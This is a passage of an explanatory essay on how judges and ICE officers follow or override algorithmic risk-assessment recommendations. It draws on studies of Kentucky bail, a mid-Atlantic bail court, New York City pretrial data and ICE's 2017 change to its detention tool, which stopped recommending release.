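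Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. They made up 7 percent of cases, and any judge could see without a label that they were low risk. The rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

| Defendants | Lenient bail at the start | Rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | About 50% |
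| Close to the 14-point cut-off | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30 to 40% |
| Misdemeanours with no points | 66% | About 15 points | 22% |

Only the second row includes the correction for judges who hadn't used the labels before. The first row gives an upper limit on the recommendation's effect, and the third needs no correction if the label was redundant.

If lenient bail rose from 31 to about 46 percent, judges still overrode the default in a little more than half of low- and moderate-risk cases. So the recommendation had a large effect despite a high override rate. Neither figure shows whether the overrides were right.

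### Blame and other explanations

Albright's explanation is that judges take less blame for a release that goes wrong when the state recommended it. This is the deviation penalty from the point of view of a judge who complies. In Albright's model, a judge who demands money escapes blame for the defendant's misconduct but is somewhat worse off if the defendant stays in jail.

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and jailing him would cause the judge 1 unit of discomfort. Her expected discomfort from demanding money is 0.5. If he has a 15 percent chance of misconduct and the blame would cause her 4 units of discomfort, her expected discomfort from releasing him without money bail is 0.6, so she demands money. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 3 units, the expected discomfort of releasing him falls to 0.45 and she lets him go, even though her opinion of him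 hasn't changed.

The defendants with no points are the best evidence for some effect of this kind. Judges already knew these defendants were harmless, so a recommendation that worked only by informing judges about risk should have made no difference to them. These cases also help separate the effect of the recommendation from that of supervision. The law told judges to consider GPS monitoring and other supervision for moderate-risk defendants, which may have made release easier to accept near the cut-off. It gave no such instruction for low-risk defendants, yet judges became more lenient with them too.

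But ruling out information as the cause of the effect doesn't prove that the cause was blame. The statute used the word "shall", and many judges presumably follow statutes because that is their job. Others may have taken the default as a sign of what the legislature, or their colleagues, regarded as normal. Having to give a reason, even one of only a couple of words, may have changed a few close decisions. Albright didn't measure how much blame judges expected, and her direct evidence is anecdotal. In New York City, for example, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Those judges were using a legal rule to deflect blame, but a rule that compels release does this better than a recommendation they can reject.

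The blame explanation does not easily account for the later decline in Kentucky. The default remained law, so judges could still have pointed to it in 2015 as easily as in 2011. Perhaps it protected them from blame less than they had hoped once some of the people they released had committed crimes. Or perhaps officers and judges paid close attention to the law only for a year or two, while it was new. The second possibility fits Stevenson's description of judges returning to old habits. Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimates describe the period when the recommendation was new.

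### Judges who face elections

Kentucky's judges had strong reasons to fear blame for their bail decisions, however the recommendation affected that blame. Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters punish a judge when someone the judge released commits a crime, but may never notice when a harmless person is kept in jail. They cite research in which judges gave harsher sentences as their re-election approached. Kentucky elects its circuit judges for eight-year terms, and the district judges who made the bail decisions in Albright's data also face elections.

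Stevenson and Doleac thought that compulsory risk scores could in theory give political cover to judges who wanted to be lenient. They concluded that this cover had not been enough, and that a state may have to change how it selects judges to reduce its jail population. They mainly contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the jail population fell steeply after a reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and the two governors in office around that time both supported the reform. This suggests that appointing judges may help, but New Jersey also passed a much broader package of bail reforms, so we can't attribute the difference in results to appointment alone.

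Virginia, the other state in their brief, complicates the argument. The median judge there diverted only about 40 percent of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, even though the legislature that appoints judges and decides whether to reappoint them had asked for a tool to divert low-risk offenders from prison and jail. Judges might therefore have expected more trouble for defying the tool than for following it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a legislature is less focused than a governor on carrying through an agenda. Many judges in both states may also just have disagreed with the policy.

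Elections also can't easily explain why some Kentucky judges accepted the default in most cases and others almost never did, since they all had to face voters. Voters may be more punitive in some counties than in others, and judges have their own views about who belongs in jail. Comparing the same judges early and late in their terms would help test the blame explanation. If the recommendation protects judges from voters, it should influence their decisions most shortly before an election.

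Kentucky later left less to individual judges. From January 2017, its Supreme Court authorised a standard statewide schedule for releasing low- to moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. The law firm article *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release* describes the aim as faster release, with resources saved for higher-risk defendants. A schedule would make it harder to blame any one judge for a release that goes badly, though this one covers only minor charges.

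### Black and white defendants with the same label

The Intercept reports on a 2019 study that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for white defendants with moderate scores. Stevenson interpreted this to mean that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

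Judges may produce a statewide gap like this by treating Black and white defendants differently within their own caseloads, as Stevenson suggests. But a gap can also appear even if every judge treats both groups alike, because Black defendants may more often live in counties with strict judges. Suppose one county's judge overrides the default for 80 percent of moderate-risk defendants and another's for 40 percent, regardless of race. If three-quarters of the state's Black defendants and one-quarter of its white defendants come before the stricter judge, the statewide override rates will be 70 percent for Black defendants and 50 percent for white ones.

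Kentucky's geography makes the second possibility a serious one. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, subtitled *Where Kentuckians Live Determines Whether They Stay in Jail*, found that nearly 60 percent of cases in the state were subject to money bail. Both causes may well operate together, but they call for different remedies. Giving judges feedback about their own decisions could help with the first cause but not the second, because in the second case each judge's figures would look fair.

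To separate the two, a researcher has to compare Black and white defendants who came before the same judge in the same period. The researcher also has to compare their points, because the label "moderate" covers 6 to 13 points. If Black defendants tended to have more points within that band, perhaps because police had arrested them more often, judges who reacted only to criminal history would override the default more often for them. The judges would still be treating people with the same recommendation unequally, but not necessarily because of their race.

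In either case, the gap came from the overrides. If judges had always followed the default, every moderate-risk defendant would have avoided money bail, whatever their race or county. According to The Intercept, replacing the score in 2013 did not reduce racial disparities, which is what one would expect if much of the problem lay in how judges used the recommendation.

### When the recommendation is wrong

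Full compliance would also do harm if recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the Kentucky studies can't measure that harm because nobody knows which of the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have come back to court. The effect of wrong recommendations is easier to test with sentencing guidelines, an older kind of recommendation. They give judges a suggested sentence based on the offence and the offender's record, and for many years court staff calculated these sentences by hand and sometimes made mistakes.

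Bushway, Owens and Piehl used such mistakes in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), a study that Albright summarises. It is usually hard to tell whether a judge followed a guideline or would have chosen the same sentence anyway, because the recommendation and the judge's own view both depend on the seriousness of the crime. A calculation mistake changes the recommendation but not the crime or the criminal record. The study found that recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences that judges gave. If judges had relied only on the facts of the case, these offenders should have received the same sentences as similar offenders with correct recommendations.

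The judges had the case in front of them and were free to depart from the guideline, but that didn't fully protect offenders from other people's arithmetic errors. Bail judges in Kentucky had less chance of catching such an error, because they heard only "low", "moderate" or "high" over the telephone and never saw the points. One wrong answer on the checklist could move a defendant from 13 points to 14 and take away the recommendation for release. If a judge then demanded money, the override figures would not include her decision, because the state had no recommendation for her to override.

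## Bail judges whose overrides were compared with the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether Kentucky judges who departed from an algorithm made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. Nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they developed a way to estimate those outcomes for groups of defendants. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the final article in 2025.

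The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received a written report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases. It recommended release for everyone else, usually with a condition such as regular check-ins.

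Judges could reject the tool's advice for any reason. The pretrial officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override to the judge only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. The researchers classified each decision by whether the defendant got out of jail, so if a judge set money bail against advice to release, it counted as an override only when the defendant stayed in jail. In Kentucky, researchers counted the demand for money itself as an override.

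### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Judges sometimes override the algorithm because they assess a defendant's risk differently, and sometimes only because they want to release more or fewer people than the policy calls for. To separate the two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a hypothetical version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants as the judge did.

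Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 percent of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If only 12 percent of them would have misbehaved, the judge's discretion raised misconduct by 2 percentage points:

Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

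A judge's tolerance for risk can't make her look like a bad predictor on this measure. If she were merely stricter than the policy, she would release the same people as a stricter version of the algorithm, so the two misconduct rates would match and she would score zero.

The method compares a judge who releases 75 percent of defendants with an algorithm that would detain 25 percent, although the tool the city actually used recommended detention for only 16 percent. The results measure how well judges chose whom to release, so they don't show what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

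### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They tried assuming that all of them would have behaved well, then that all of them would have behaved badly, and found that the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

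The researchers got a more precise answer from the court's rota. The court ran around the clock and judges rotated through its shifts, so a defendant's judge depended mainly on when and where the police made the arrest. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it works much like a lottery. Within the same shifts and periods, the judges' caseloads looked alike on every characteristic that the researchers could check. They could therefore use one judge's releases to learn about the kinds of defendants another judge had jailed.

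If a judge releases every defendant with a score at or below some cut-off, all of their outcomes can be observed, so the defendants' misconduct rate is the true average for that group. The other judges saw the same mix of people, so the same rate applies to their defendants in that score range.

Where no judge released everyone in a group, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against her release rate for the group, then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if misconduct was 13 percent for judges who released 80 percent of the group and 13.5 percent for judges who released 90 percent, the line would reach 14 percent at full release. With the real data, the estimates were 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those the tool recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this at other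 score cut-offs to get the expected misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate that judges had chosen.

Extending a line beyond the data is the most doubtful step, since the real relationship may not be straight. Here the line only had to extend a little, because some judges released more than 95 percent of defendants. A more flexible curve lowered the estimate for all defendants from 14.7 to 13.5 percent. The researchers also tried stopping at the most lenient judge for each group and assuming the best or worst case for the few remaining defendants. Even then, they estimated that at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

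### Most judges did worse

On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, at the release rates they had chosen. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent had a higher misconduct rate than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The abstract of the published article by Angelova and colleagues gives the same 90 and 10 percent figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The 2.4 points and the 69 percent come from the 2023 working paper. The 69 percent has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40 to more than 95 percent. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain.

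The judges seem to have done worse than chance. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent went on to misbehave, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. This estimate is uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 percent would change it by about six points. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the judges were jailing the riskier people.

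Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have released everyone and had a lower misconduct rate, although the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants because more people would have been free to commit them. They estimate that about 1,950 more people a year would have been released, gaining $58 million in earnings and government benefits. They also estimate that letting the algorithm choose whom to release, while keeping the judges' existing release rates, would have prevented about 300 incidents a year, a benefit they value at $2.8 million. On these estimates, needless detention cost much more than badly chosen releases.

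The algorithm was also a fairly simple points system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's tool with a machine-learning model, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95 percent.

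### Similar override rates, different results

The researchers called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group can therefore include a judge who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, however, the high-skill judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill judges increased it by 3.5 points. Luck doesn't explain all of the difference, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half well.

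The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants. They released nearly the same share of people at every risk score. Among defendants with the same score, both groups were about 2 percentage points more likely to release someone charged with a drug offence, and 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. A court manager could not have used override rates, or even the defendants' risk scores and criminal records, to tell which judges were improving on the algorithm.

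To find out why the groups differed, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that the tool used. The two models had almost identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the tool's. The high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. So the high-skill judges were probably making good use of information the tool didn't have, while the low-skill judges were mostly adding noise.

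Judges in this court generally made up their minds from the written report before they had spoken to the defendant or the lawyers, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. Most of their private information, meaning what they knew and the tool didn't, was in that report. It included whether the defendant was homeless or might threaten a victim. In a court with longer hearings, judges would have more useful facts to draw on, but also more opportunities to be swayed by someone's manner.

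The low-skill judges gave too much weight to some of these facts and too little to others. They were much less likely than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct.

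They were also 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, and their results were especially poor when they did. To set bail well, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, and the report included no financial information. Money bail can let a risky defendant with savings go free and keep a harmless one in jail because he can't pay.

High-skill judges relied more on release conditions such as supervision, drug treatment and orders not to contact a victim, which might prevent misconduct. If so, part of what the study measures as skill at choosing whom to release is skill at managing people after release. Better predictions alone then wouldn't enable the other judges to match them.

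Low-skill judges also released fewer defendants after hearing a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. The next defendants had nothing to do with that crime, and the judge usually wasn't the one who had released the person arrested. Among all judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white ones. It was concentrated among defendants whom the tool recommended for release, so the court's override rate would have gone up during those few days. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

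Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, low-skill judges reported giving more weight to race, and high-skill judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Years of experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict whether a judge was high-skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but this result is uncertain because the sample had only 62 judges. The researchers treat all of these explanations as suggestive.

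### What the judges were trying to do

Calling these judges unskilled assumes that they were trying to do what the study measures. By law, judges in this city had to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new crimes, and they could consider other facts only if those facts affected that risk. The method assumes that judges followed the law and so released the defendants who seemed least risky first.

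But a judge might reasonably worry more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each type of incident by its cost to society. On that definition, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. More than 90 percent of the judges originally labelled low-skill still did worse, so a greater concern about serious crime doesn't explain their results.

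About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

Some judges may still have had aims that the law forbids, such as punishing people before trial. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge would be failing at her legal task but might not be bad at prediction. They also warn that their approach is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims and a prediction of reoffending covers only one.

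In a related study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) looked at bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much less likely to override advice to detain high-risk defendants, as one would expect if they feared blame for releasing someone the tool had marked as dangerous. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election, and misconduct rates changed little.

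### Judges who follow release advice more often

In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges by how often they followed a pretrial tool's recommendations to release defendants. They found that 15 percent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent did so more than 70 percent of the time. RAND's summary does not name the court system or describe how it assigned cases to judges.

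Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, yet the share of defendants who offended again was no different. The researchers calculated this share for all the defendants assigned to each group of judges, including those who stayed in jail, which avoids much of the problem of observing outcomes only for released defendants.

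The comparison is fair only if both groups of judges saw similar defendants. If the stricter judges worked in areas with more dangerous defendants, their extra detentions might have prevented crimes and lowered their recidivism rate to that of the other judges. This is a real possibility, since the area a judge represented helped predict how often she followed the advice. Her age and previous occupation did too, but about half of the variation between judges was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers observed.

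Judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges with low following rates took the advice more often, more people could go free and racial gaps would narrow, with no effect on public safety. If the judges' caseloads were comparable, this finding is a strong argument against most of the overrides by judges with low following rates.

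The mid-Atlantic study measured something different from RAND's, so its finding that the frequency of overrides had no clear relationship to a judge's performance does not conflict with the RAND result. RAND counted only overrides of advice to release, which nearly always mean more detention, and asked whether the extra detention reduced crime. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed and asked whether the judge had chosen the right people to release. Their data also contain a result close to RAND's, in that judges who released more defendants did not have higher misconduct rates among those they released.

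### New York City's release recommendations

New York City's pretrial tool predicts only whether people will return to court. The Criminal Justice Agency, which runs the tool, interviews people before their first hearing and scores them from 0 to 25. The tool then recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

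| Charge | Cases in which the tool recommended release on recognizance | Share of those cases in which judges followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Judges who rejected the advice did not always send people to jail. In the violent felony cases with a recommendation for release on recognizance, judges set bail or ordered detention 41 percent of the time. They overrode the recommendation in another 29 percent of these cases, most of which presumably ended in supervised release, a much milder outcome.

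The tool recommended release at similar rates for each racial group: 87 percent of Black people, 88 percent of Hispanic people and 85 percent of white people. But in violent felony cases, judges followed its advice for 26 percent of Black people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and 43 percent of white people. They set bail for 44, 39 and 29 percent of these groups, respectively.

The 17-point gap between Black and white people shrank to 9 points when the researchers accounted for other characteristics, such as criminal history and housing. The other 8 points could still be harmful. The tool had already counted criminal history and housing before it recommended release, so judges who held them against a defendant were probably counting them twice. This could widen the racial gap even if the judges had no racial motive.

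The remaining 9 points could come from bias against Black defendants or from facts that the researchers couldn't observe. Differences between courts make the gap harder to interpret, as they did with the racial gap in Kentucky. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed advice to release 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and 58 percent in Brooklyn, but only 39 to 43 percent in the city's other three boroughs.

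For most charges, Bronx judges released more people than other judges did, whatever the tool recommended. They were more likely both to follow recommendations for release and to override recommendations against it, so their high rate of following the first kind does not show that they trusted the tool more. Policies of the borough prosecutors may also have contributed to the higher release rates, since judges hear prosecutors' requests for bail.

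### Error, bias or a different view of risk

Goh and colleagues think that New York judges overrate the importance of criminal history and unstable housing. They cite research showing that people charged with violent felonies are no less likely to return to court, and they recommend training judges in the evidence behind the tool. If judges are trying to predict court attendance, they are wrong to treat a violent charge as a sign that someone will flee.

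Many of the judges may be worried about violence rather than missed court dates. New York law requires bail decisions to be based on the defendant's return to court, and doesn't allow judges to detain people because they seem dangerous. But the law also lists many factors that judges must consider. Since 2022 it has required them in all cases to consider any history of using or possessing guns, and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who reads that list could easily think that the legislature wanted her to be careful with violent defendants, and training in predicting court attendance would not change her mind.

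It may also be misleading to describe judges as having a different cut-off for acceptable risk. When ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science group, asked how likely a defendant should be to return to court for a judge to grant release on recognizance, one New York judge replied, "I have never thought about it that way." According to ideas42, judges weigh reasons for and against release rather than calculating a percentage. A researcher can still estimate the cut-off that best fits a judge's decisions, but the judge may never have chosen one.

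The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is much lower than the 90 percent in the mid-Atlantic study, but the two figures measure different things. Rambachan's is a minimum for the share of judges who make systematic errors, and a judge who makes none can still predict less accurately than an algorithm.

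Some departures from a recommendation don't reflect any opinion about it. Goh and colleagues can't tell whether judges looked at the tool's recommendations, and the high following rate for misdemeanours may just mean that judges release most people charged with minor offences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored its recommendations. The study attributes this mainly to organisational factors, such as differences in how counties handle investigations before sentencing, rather than to distrust of algorithms. Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised this particular tool.

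### When a high override rate is informative

Employers have an advantage over bail courts because they can see how the people they hire turn out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), which Angelova and colleagues summarise, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. An employer could therefore use override rates to decide whose decisions to review first, at least among managers hiring for similar jobs from similar applicants.

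The same inference would have been wrong in the mid-Atlantic court, where judges who overrode more often were not clearly better or worse than the others. In medicine, the opposite might even be true. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. Override rates are therefore useful for comparing people only after someone has checked that, in that workplace, people with higher rates get worse results.

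An override rate can also be informative by itself if it is far higher than the share of recommendations that could be wrong. If the imaginary reviewers had overridden 700 of the 1,000 recommendations when only 100 were wrong, at most one in seven overrides could have corrected a mistake.

New York's violent felony cases are close to this situation. Judges overrode advice to release in 70 percent of them. Among people with this recommendation who were released in 2022 and 2023, across all charges, 90 percent came to every court date. If the people judges restricted would have been equally reliable, at least six of every seven overrides restricted someone who would have attended anyway.

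The people affected by overrides may have been less reliable, since the 90 percent covers only people whom judges chose to release. But even if 30 percent of the people with violent felony charges and a recommendation for release would have missed a court date, at most 30 of every 70 overrides would have applied to people who would have missed one. Most of the overrides would still have been unnecessary for getting people to court.

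In the mid-Atlantic city, the same test cannot show whether judges were wrong to override advice to release. Judges rejected 12 percent of those recommendations, and an estimated 13.8 percent of the defendants recommended for release would have missed court or been arrested again, so every override could in principle have been right. Researchers needed data on 62 judges and the near-random assignment of their cases to find that most of the judges were choosing badly.

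## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, decides whether many of the people it arrests wait for their immigration hearings in detention or at home. Since 2012 its officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help them choose. They consider whether someone will disappear or harm others, as bail judges do, but unlike judges they answer to supervisors, and their employer controls the tool. In June 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release.

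### How the tool reaches a recommendation

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the algorithm from more than 1,700 pages of government records, obtained through years of requests and a lawsuit. An officer first interviews the migrant and records any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness or pregnancy. The program then uses ICE's databases to check whether the law makes detention mandatory. Next it rates the migrant's danger to the public, mostly from criminal history, and risk of flight, mostly from interview answers. Each rating is low, medium or high.

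The two ratings together originally led to one of four results: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which gives no advice. The officer must record whether she agrees with the recommendation and give reasons if she doesn't. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and her comments and makes the final decision. An officer who wants to release someone against the tool's advice therefore has to write an explanation and persuade a supervisor.

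Migrants whose detention isn't mandatory can ask an immigration judge to reconsider it, but neither they nor the judge sees the tool's assessment. This secrecy helped hide a legal mistake. The program treated a conviction for violating a protection order as a ground for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made it one. Evans and Koulish think the mistake may have led to thousands of recommendations for detention without bond. Any officer or supervisor who compared the recommendation with the statute could have noticed it.

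### Rewriting the tool to match its users

In February 2013, just after ICE had introduced the tool nationwide, supervisors were overriding 25 percent of its recommendations. The two most common reasons both led supervisors to change "eligible for bond" to detention without bond. One was that the migrant was in a fast-track deportation process. The other was a record of drunk driving, because some field offices had a policy of never offering bond to people with one. ICE had told supervisors that the tool did not replace local policy.

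ICE responded by revising the tool's scoring in January 2014, and told its offices that it expected supervisors to need fewer overrides as a result. It raised drug possession from a low-severity to a medium-severity offence and lowered the number of points needed for a "medium" danger rating. Someone with a single possession charge from the past five years could no longer get a recommendation for release. A supervisor who wanted to detain that person had previously needed to override the tool and explain why, but now the tool either left the decision to her or recommended detention.

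ICE made some revisions more lenient, lowering the severity assigned to petty theft and illegal re-entry. But Evans and Koulish found no evidence in the records that people with "low" ratings had been committing crimes after release. ICE had treated the overrides as a sign that the tool was wrong, and changed it to match the decisions of the people it was supposed to advise.

*The Human Factor* looked for this pattern in 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. It compared how often ICE staff disagreed with low-risk and high-risk ratings, and found that larger gaps between the two rates led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. It concludes that ICE updated a tool meant to reduce bias so that it accommodated the punitive bias of officers and supervisors. A drop in the override rate after such an update shows only that the tool's recommendations are closer to what staff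 would have decided themselves.

In February 2015 ICE removed bond from the tool's recommendations. It also replaced most of the flight-risk factors, such as community ties, with ones based on the Obama administration's enforcement priorities, especially whether someone had entered the country after 1 January 2014. Evans and Koulish argue that by then the "risk" ratings largely measured whom the government most wanted to deport. Their argument is persuasive for flight risk, because a recent arrival date is by itself weak evidence of whether someone will come to a hearing.

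### The change of June 2017

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studied what happened when ICE removed the release recommendation from its detention tool on 5 June 2017. The tool could then recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. As a result, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

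Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that an ICE spokesman confirmed the tool no longer recommended release, but said that deportation officers always made the final decision. He also said that the tool could still give advice about bond. Evans and Koulish's records and a later court settlement contradict this.

Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which compares cases just before a sudden change with cases just after it. The people ICE arrested in early June should have been much like those it arrested in late May, so a sudden shift in decisions between the two periods was probably caused by whatever changed at that time. Hausman reports that releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent.

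Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's recommendation. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations, and had no demographic data to show which groups were harmed most.

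Even before the change, ICE officers overrode advice to release well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers so rarely rejected advice to detain. The mid-Atlantic bail judges, for example, rejected such advice more than half the time.

### Why the override rate gave so little warning

The table uses invented numbers, not ICE's figures, to show how a change like this can affect an override rate. The numbers fit the broad pattern that Hausman found.

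| Out of 1,000 cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to detain | 690, with 7 overridden | 930, with 30 overridden |
| Advice to release | 100, with 60 overridden | None |
| Referred to a supervisor | 210, with 53 released | 70, with 20 released |
| Overrides as a share of all advice | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| People released | 100 | 50 |

In this example, the overall override rate falls by more than half, and the number of people released halves. Most of the earlier overrides were decisions to detain people whom the tool would have released. Officials still detain those people after the change, but these decisions now count as agreement with the tool.

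The override rate for recommendations to detain is more useful, because it should have risen sharply if officials were judging cases as they had before. To keep releasing 100 people, including 20 from referrals, they would have had to override 80 of the 930 recommendations to detain, or 8.6 percent. In the example they override only 3.2 percent, up from 1 percent. Someone could easily mistake that small rise for normal variation unless they knew that ICE had changed the tool and had worked out how large the rise should be.

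Hausman didn't measure whether the people concerned would have fled or committed crimes, so the study doesn't prove that the extra detentions were mistakes. The old tool may have recommended release for some people who should have been detained. But ICE changed the tool's advice because it wanted to detain more people, and the officers who were supposed to check that advice mostly followed it.

### The tool or the policy

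Officers may have been following the Trump administration's enforcement policy rather than the tool, but the timing suggests the policy wasn't the full explanation. The administration had been in office since January, and a general move towards detention would probably have reduced releases over months rather than halving them when the software was updated. However, if managers also told officers that week to detain more people, Hausman's method couldn't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the update.

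After the June 2017 change, supervisors more often overruled officers who released people against the tool's advice, which suggests that pressure from above played some part. These releases should have been easier for supervisors to accept than the rare ones before the change, because they probably included many people whom the old tool would have recommended for release or referred.

Hausman suggests that the tool's advice may have had more influence because ICE officers lack the independence of judges. To an employee, a recommendation from the agency's own software also shows what management wants, so following the tool and following the policy may be nearly the same thing. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges could reject the legislature's default without answering to a supervisor. It still matters whether the tool or management influenced ICE officers more, because restoring the release recommendation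 would do little if they were mainly responding to their managers.

### The New York lawsuit

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) used a public records request to learn how ICE's New York office was using the tool. ICE released the data only after the group sued, according to the NYCLU. In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, brought a class action. They alleged that the office had adopted an unannounced policy of refusing to release virtually everyone, although the law required it to consider each person individually.

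In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein relied heavily on figures from Hausman, the plaintiffs' data expert. Between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, the office released about 16 percent of people and set bond for another 13 percent. From then until September 2019, it released under 2 percent and set bond for almost nobody. Even among people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk, the share released or offered bond fell from about 47 to 4 percent.

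These averages cover several years, so they don't isolate the June 2017 change as Hausman's later study does. Hellerstein thought the shift could have come at any point between 2015 and 2017. ICE denied having a no-release policy and said most of the people it arrested had criminal records or pending charges. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of 2,477 did. The figures for low-risk people weaken this argument, but ICE changed the scoring during this period, so "low risk" didn't mean the same thing throughout.

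In its defence, ICE also argued that its staff were overriding the tool's recommendations more often, which would suggest that they were using their own judgement. Hellerstein replied that this did not explain why refusals of release had risen so steeply. The Intercept also reports that the New York office had departed from the tool less than 1 percent of the time since 2017, so the increase started from a very low rate.

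According to the plaintiffs, about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained later won release on bond from immigration judges. The judges heard these cases weeks or months after the arrest, often with more evidence, so some disagreement with ICE was to be expected. But it is hard to see how officers who were really assessing each person could have found almost nobody suitable for release.

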